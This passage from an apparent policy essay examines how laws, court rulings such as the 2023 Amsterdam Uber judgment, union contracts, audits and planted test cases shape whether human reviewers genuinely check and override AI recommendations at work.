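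However, checking the system's own data can sometimes reveal its mistakes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who looked only at the system's incident count would confirm the penalty, but one who watched its video would see the other car.

The law can make accepting an AI's recommendation more work than overriding it, whereas most software does the reverse. Under SB 947, a reviewer who accepts a recommendation to dismiss someone has to corroborate it, and the employer must send the employee written notice that a human has corroborated it. Rejecting the recommendation requires neither step. If corroboration takes 20 minutes and rejection takes two, a busy reviewer has a reason to reject doubtful cases. But if she can corroborate a dismissal by glancing at the same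 figure again, the difference in time almost disappears.

SB 947 does not expressly protect the reviewer. It bans retaliation against an employee who uses rights under the law, complains of a violation, cooperates in an investigation or otherwise helps enforce the law. A reviewer who loses her bonus for refusing to corroborate a dismissal could argue that her refusal helped enforce the law. She might win, but she can't count on that when deciding whether to go against her manager.

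Employers also have only a modest reason to pay for careful checks. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so if a proper review costs $40 in staff time, skipping it is cheaper unless the chance of a penalty is above 8 per cent. Courts can award more, but workers can't sue under the law themselves. According to the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, only the labor commissioner, the state attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce it. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have let workers sue for damages.

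Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system to discipline an employee, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. A file showing what the reviewer examined would be useful evidence, so employers have a reason to give reviewers time to compile one.

### How a Dutch court tested human review at Uber

Employers in Europe also often have to prove that their human review is real, because EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this rule to four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber's defence was that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols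 required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

The court held that the decisions about three of the drivers were automated anyway. Uber had not explained how the employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made genuine human involvement plausible. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Kraków, and that Uber had not shown that its review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, a lower court had accepted Uber's account of the reviews.

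The court therefore looked for signs that the reviewers had affected the decision, and a written procedure was not enough. This test does not directly change the consequences of an override for the employee in Kraków, and the accounts of the ruling don't mention whether the court examined her targets or whether her manager tracked her disagreements. But it gives Uber a reason to want some overrides on record, because a company whose reviewers have approved all of the last 1,000 deactivations will struggle to show that they affect decisions.

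An employer could easily satisfy such a test by telling reviewers to reject a few cases a month or to hold a ten-minute call after they have already decided. The call would still be more useful than the quota, because a driver can tell the reviewer something the software doesn't know, such as that a passenger cancelled a trip after the driver had gone to the pickup point.

Penalties for Uber have since grown. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that a court imposed that sum because Uber had not given two drivers the information it owed them about their dismissals. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) describes a much larger fine, which followed complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had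 automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

A fine of that size could lead a company to hire more reviewers and give them more time. It could also lead the company to demand that every file look thorough, since a file's appearance is easier to check than whether the reviewer felt free to disagree.

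*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) criticises the court's 2023 ruling for limiting the right to an explanation of an algorithm's logic to fully automated decisions. A company can avoid explaining the algorithm to drivers by proving genuine human involvement, even if the algorithm's score largely determined the result. The Platform Work Directive closes this gap for platforms by giving workers the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. For suspensions and refusals to pay, the platform must also give written reasons, so accepting such a decision takes a reviewer slightly more work than cancelling it.

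### Union contracts

Unions can bargain for protections that legislators have left out. Hertel-Fernandez (2026) surveyed 1,634 American union members in January and February 2025 for *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*. He asked whether their contracts required employers to give notice of new monitoring tools, explain how they would use the data, limit what they collected, or let workers see the data, correct it, or dispute decisions based on it.

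Thirty-eight per cent reported at least one of these terms and 42 per cent did not know whether they had any, so about two-thirds of those who could answer reported a term. The most common was notice, at 23 per cent, while 12 per cent reported a right to correct data. These are members' beliefs about their contracts, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

All six terms protect the worker whom the system evaluates, and none protects a person who overrides it. They could still help an overseer indirectly. If a worker has formally corrected the data, a manager who then cancels a warning can point to the correction if anyone questions her. Members with a right to correct data were more likely to feel that they understood the tools and had a say in how their employer used technology. The right to dispute a decision was not clearly linked to having a say. These are only correlations, and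 an employer that agrees to such terms may also listen to its staff more in general.

Fifty-one per cent of members with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported at least one term, compared with 36 per cent of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Unions that had prepared to strike, or had invited members to bargaining sessions, were about 7 percentage points more likely to have one, which suggests that employers don't readily agree to these terms.

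A contract could go further and bar the employer from disciplining anyone for a good-faith override or using override rates in appraisals. This might work for nurses who disagree with a hospital's software. It would help less for a manager who decides whether to cancel a warehouse worker's warning, because American labour law generally excludes supervisors from collective bargaining. Employers would object that good faith is hard to disprove, so the clause could protect people who override carelessly.

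SB 947 gives California's unions some leverage because it does not apply where a collective agreement explicitly waives it, sets out pay and conditions, and provides protection from algorithmic management. An employer that wants the waiver might offer protection for reviewers in return.

### Records that managers can't use for punishment

Airlines have long collected detailed records of their pilots' work under rules that limit punishment. In a flight-data monitoring programme, an airline analyses recordings from ordinary flights to find events such as an overly fast approach. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration does not use data from an approved programme to take action against an airline or its pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Many airlines also let only a few trusted people, often including a pilots' union representative, identify the crew behind a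 recording.

An insurer could treat its overrides in the same way. Analysts would study every decision to find out where the software fails, but a reviewer's manager would see only results for the whole team. This would reduce *k* and *V* while keeping the information. It would not reduce them to zero, because a reviewer may still be embarrassed when an analyst asks about a mistake. The protection also depends on her believing that her manager can't see her figures.

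Aviation offers only indirect evidence that this would lead to better overrides, because airlines adopted these programmes to learn about hazards, not to make pilots more willing to disagree with the autopilot. The monitoring could even have the opposite effect. Pilots who fly an approach by hand usually stray further from the ideal path than the autopilot would, so they are more likely to trigger an event that somebody reviews. If they leave the autopilot on to avoid this, they get less practice for when it fails.

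The simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues is slightly reassuring, because making pilots accountable had no significant effect on errors involving automation. But those pilots were not deciding whether to switch the autopilot off, and no one was going to call them a week later about a rough approach. An airline could test the concern directly by comparing how often crews fly by hand before and after it changes who can identify them in the data.

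The main objection is that some overseers override badly, as most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did, and their employers need to identify them. Airlines don't depend on flight data to identify weak pilots, because pilots must also pass regular skill tests. An employer that shields its reviewers' everyday decisions would likewise need a separate way to test the reviewers' skill.

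### Planted cases

One such test mixes cases with known answers into the ordinary work, as airports do with Threat Image Projection. This gives an employer much more information than everyday overrides do. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 recommendations a week and the employer plants errors in four of them. Over ten weeks, a reviewer who finds 80 per cent of errors would catch about 32 of the 40 planted, and one who finds 40 per cent would catch about 16, a difference very unlikely to be due to luck. If each case takes ten minutes, the test takes 40 minutes of the reviewer's week, plus the time needed to prepare the cases.

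Planted errors can also offset the burden of overriding. If the system is really wrong in about two of the 200 cases, four of the six errors she could find each week are planted. Suppose each override imposes a burden of 2 on her, and she earns a credit of 3 for each planted error she corrects. She can't tell which errors are planted, so each error she corrects earns her 2 on average, which equals the burden. A mistaken override earns nothing, so she has no reason to reject recommendations at random.

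If an employer looks only at the share of planted errors a reviewer catches, a reviewer who overrides everything gets a perfect score. The test therefore also needs cases in which the AI's recommendation looks doubtful but is right, and the employer has to count how many of these the reviewer wrongly rejects.

The evidence for using planted test cases with AI is mostly theoretical. Yin and colleagues proved that they can motivate checking in their model, and airports have shown that they are practical for X-ray images. A convincing medical file is harder to fake than an image of a knife in a suitcase. An insurer could use old claims whose outcome it already knows and change only the recommendation, but a reviewer might recognise the test by remembering the patient or noticing an out-of-date form.

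A planted error can also do harm if it takes effect, so the software must stop a planted denial before a letter goes out, even if the reviewer approves it. Staff may also resent the deception and trust their employer less. Telling them in advance how many tests to expect and what the results will affect would reduce the resentment without revealing which cases are tests.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as overriding

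Asking reviewers for a reason whether they accept or override a flag would remove the extra work that Allegheny County attached to overriding, but reviewers still might not read the case. Cigna's doctors could already paste in a nurse's reasons, and an employer that asks for 200 explanations a week will probably get a lot of pasted text.

The employer could make a narrower request, asking the reviewer to name one fact from the file that the software did not use and say whether it supports the recommendation. This would be harder to do without reading the file. For the Cigna patient with the injured hip, a reviewer looking for such a fact would probably have noticed that the neck ultrasound did not match the injury. If this takes a minute per case, 200 cases add more than three hours to the week, so the employer has to lower its speed target or the reviewer will spend less time reading.

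The employer could save time by asking for reasons only in a random tenth of cases, chosen after the reviewer has decided. She would then have to be ready to explain any decision, but would write only 20 explanations. The laboratory evidence for process accountability partly supports this idea, although it also suggests that people who know what their manager wants to hear will write that.

### Auditing acceptances too

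An audit compares a reviewer's decisions with a second opinion. Many employers are likely to look hardest at overrides, because there are fewer of them and somebody has already marked them as unusual. This makes a person who never overrides look faultless. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Reviewer who checks | Reviewer who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
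| Correct overrides | 50 | 0 |
| Mistaken overrides | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 50 | 100 |
| Mistakes found by auditing overrides only | 10 | 0 |
| All mistakes | 60 | 100 |

To raise *F* as well as *V*, the employer also has to audit some acceptances. For the reviewer who checks, it could re-examine all 60 overrides and a tenth of the 940 acceptances, for a total of 154 cases. At 15 minutes each, that takes 38.5 hours.

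The results would be too imprecise to justify punishing her, because the sample of 94 acceptances should contain about five errors but could easily contain two or nine. The employer would do better to combine several months of results, or to use the whole team's figures to see which kinds of case need more attention.

The second reviewer can also make mistakes. If she sees the AI's recommendation, she may defer to it and confirm that the overseer was right to agree. Hiding both the recommendation and the overseer's decision from her avoids this. Competent people can still disagree about some cases, such as whether a minor allegation against a family deserves an investigation. The employer could measure how often they disagree by giving some cases to two people without any AI recommendation. If the two disagree in 15 per cent of those cases, a similar rate of disagreement between the second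 reviewer and the overseer is weak evidence that the overseer has done anything wrong.
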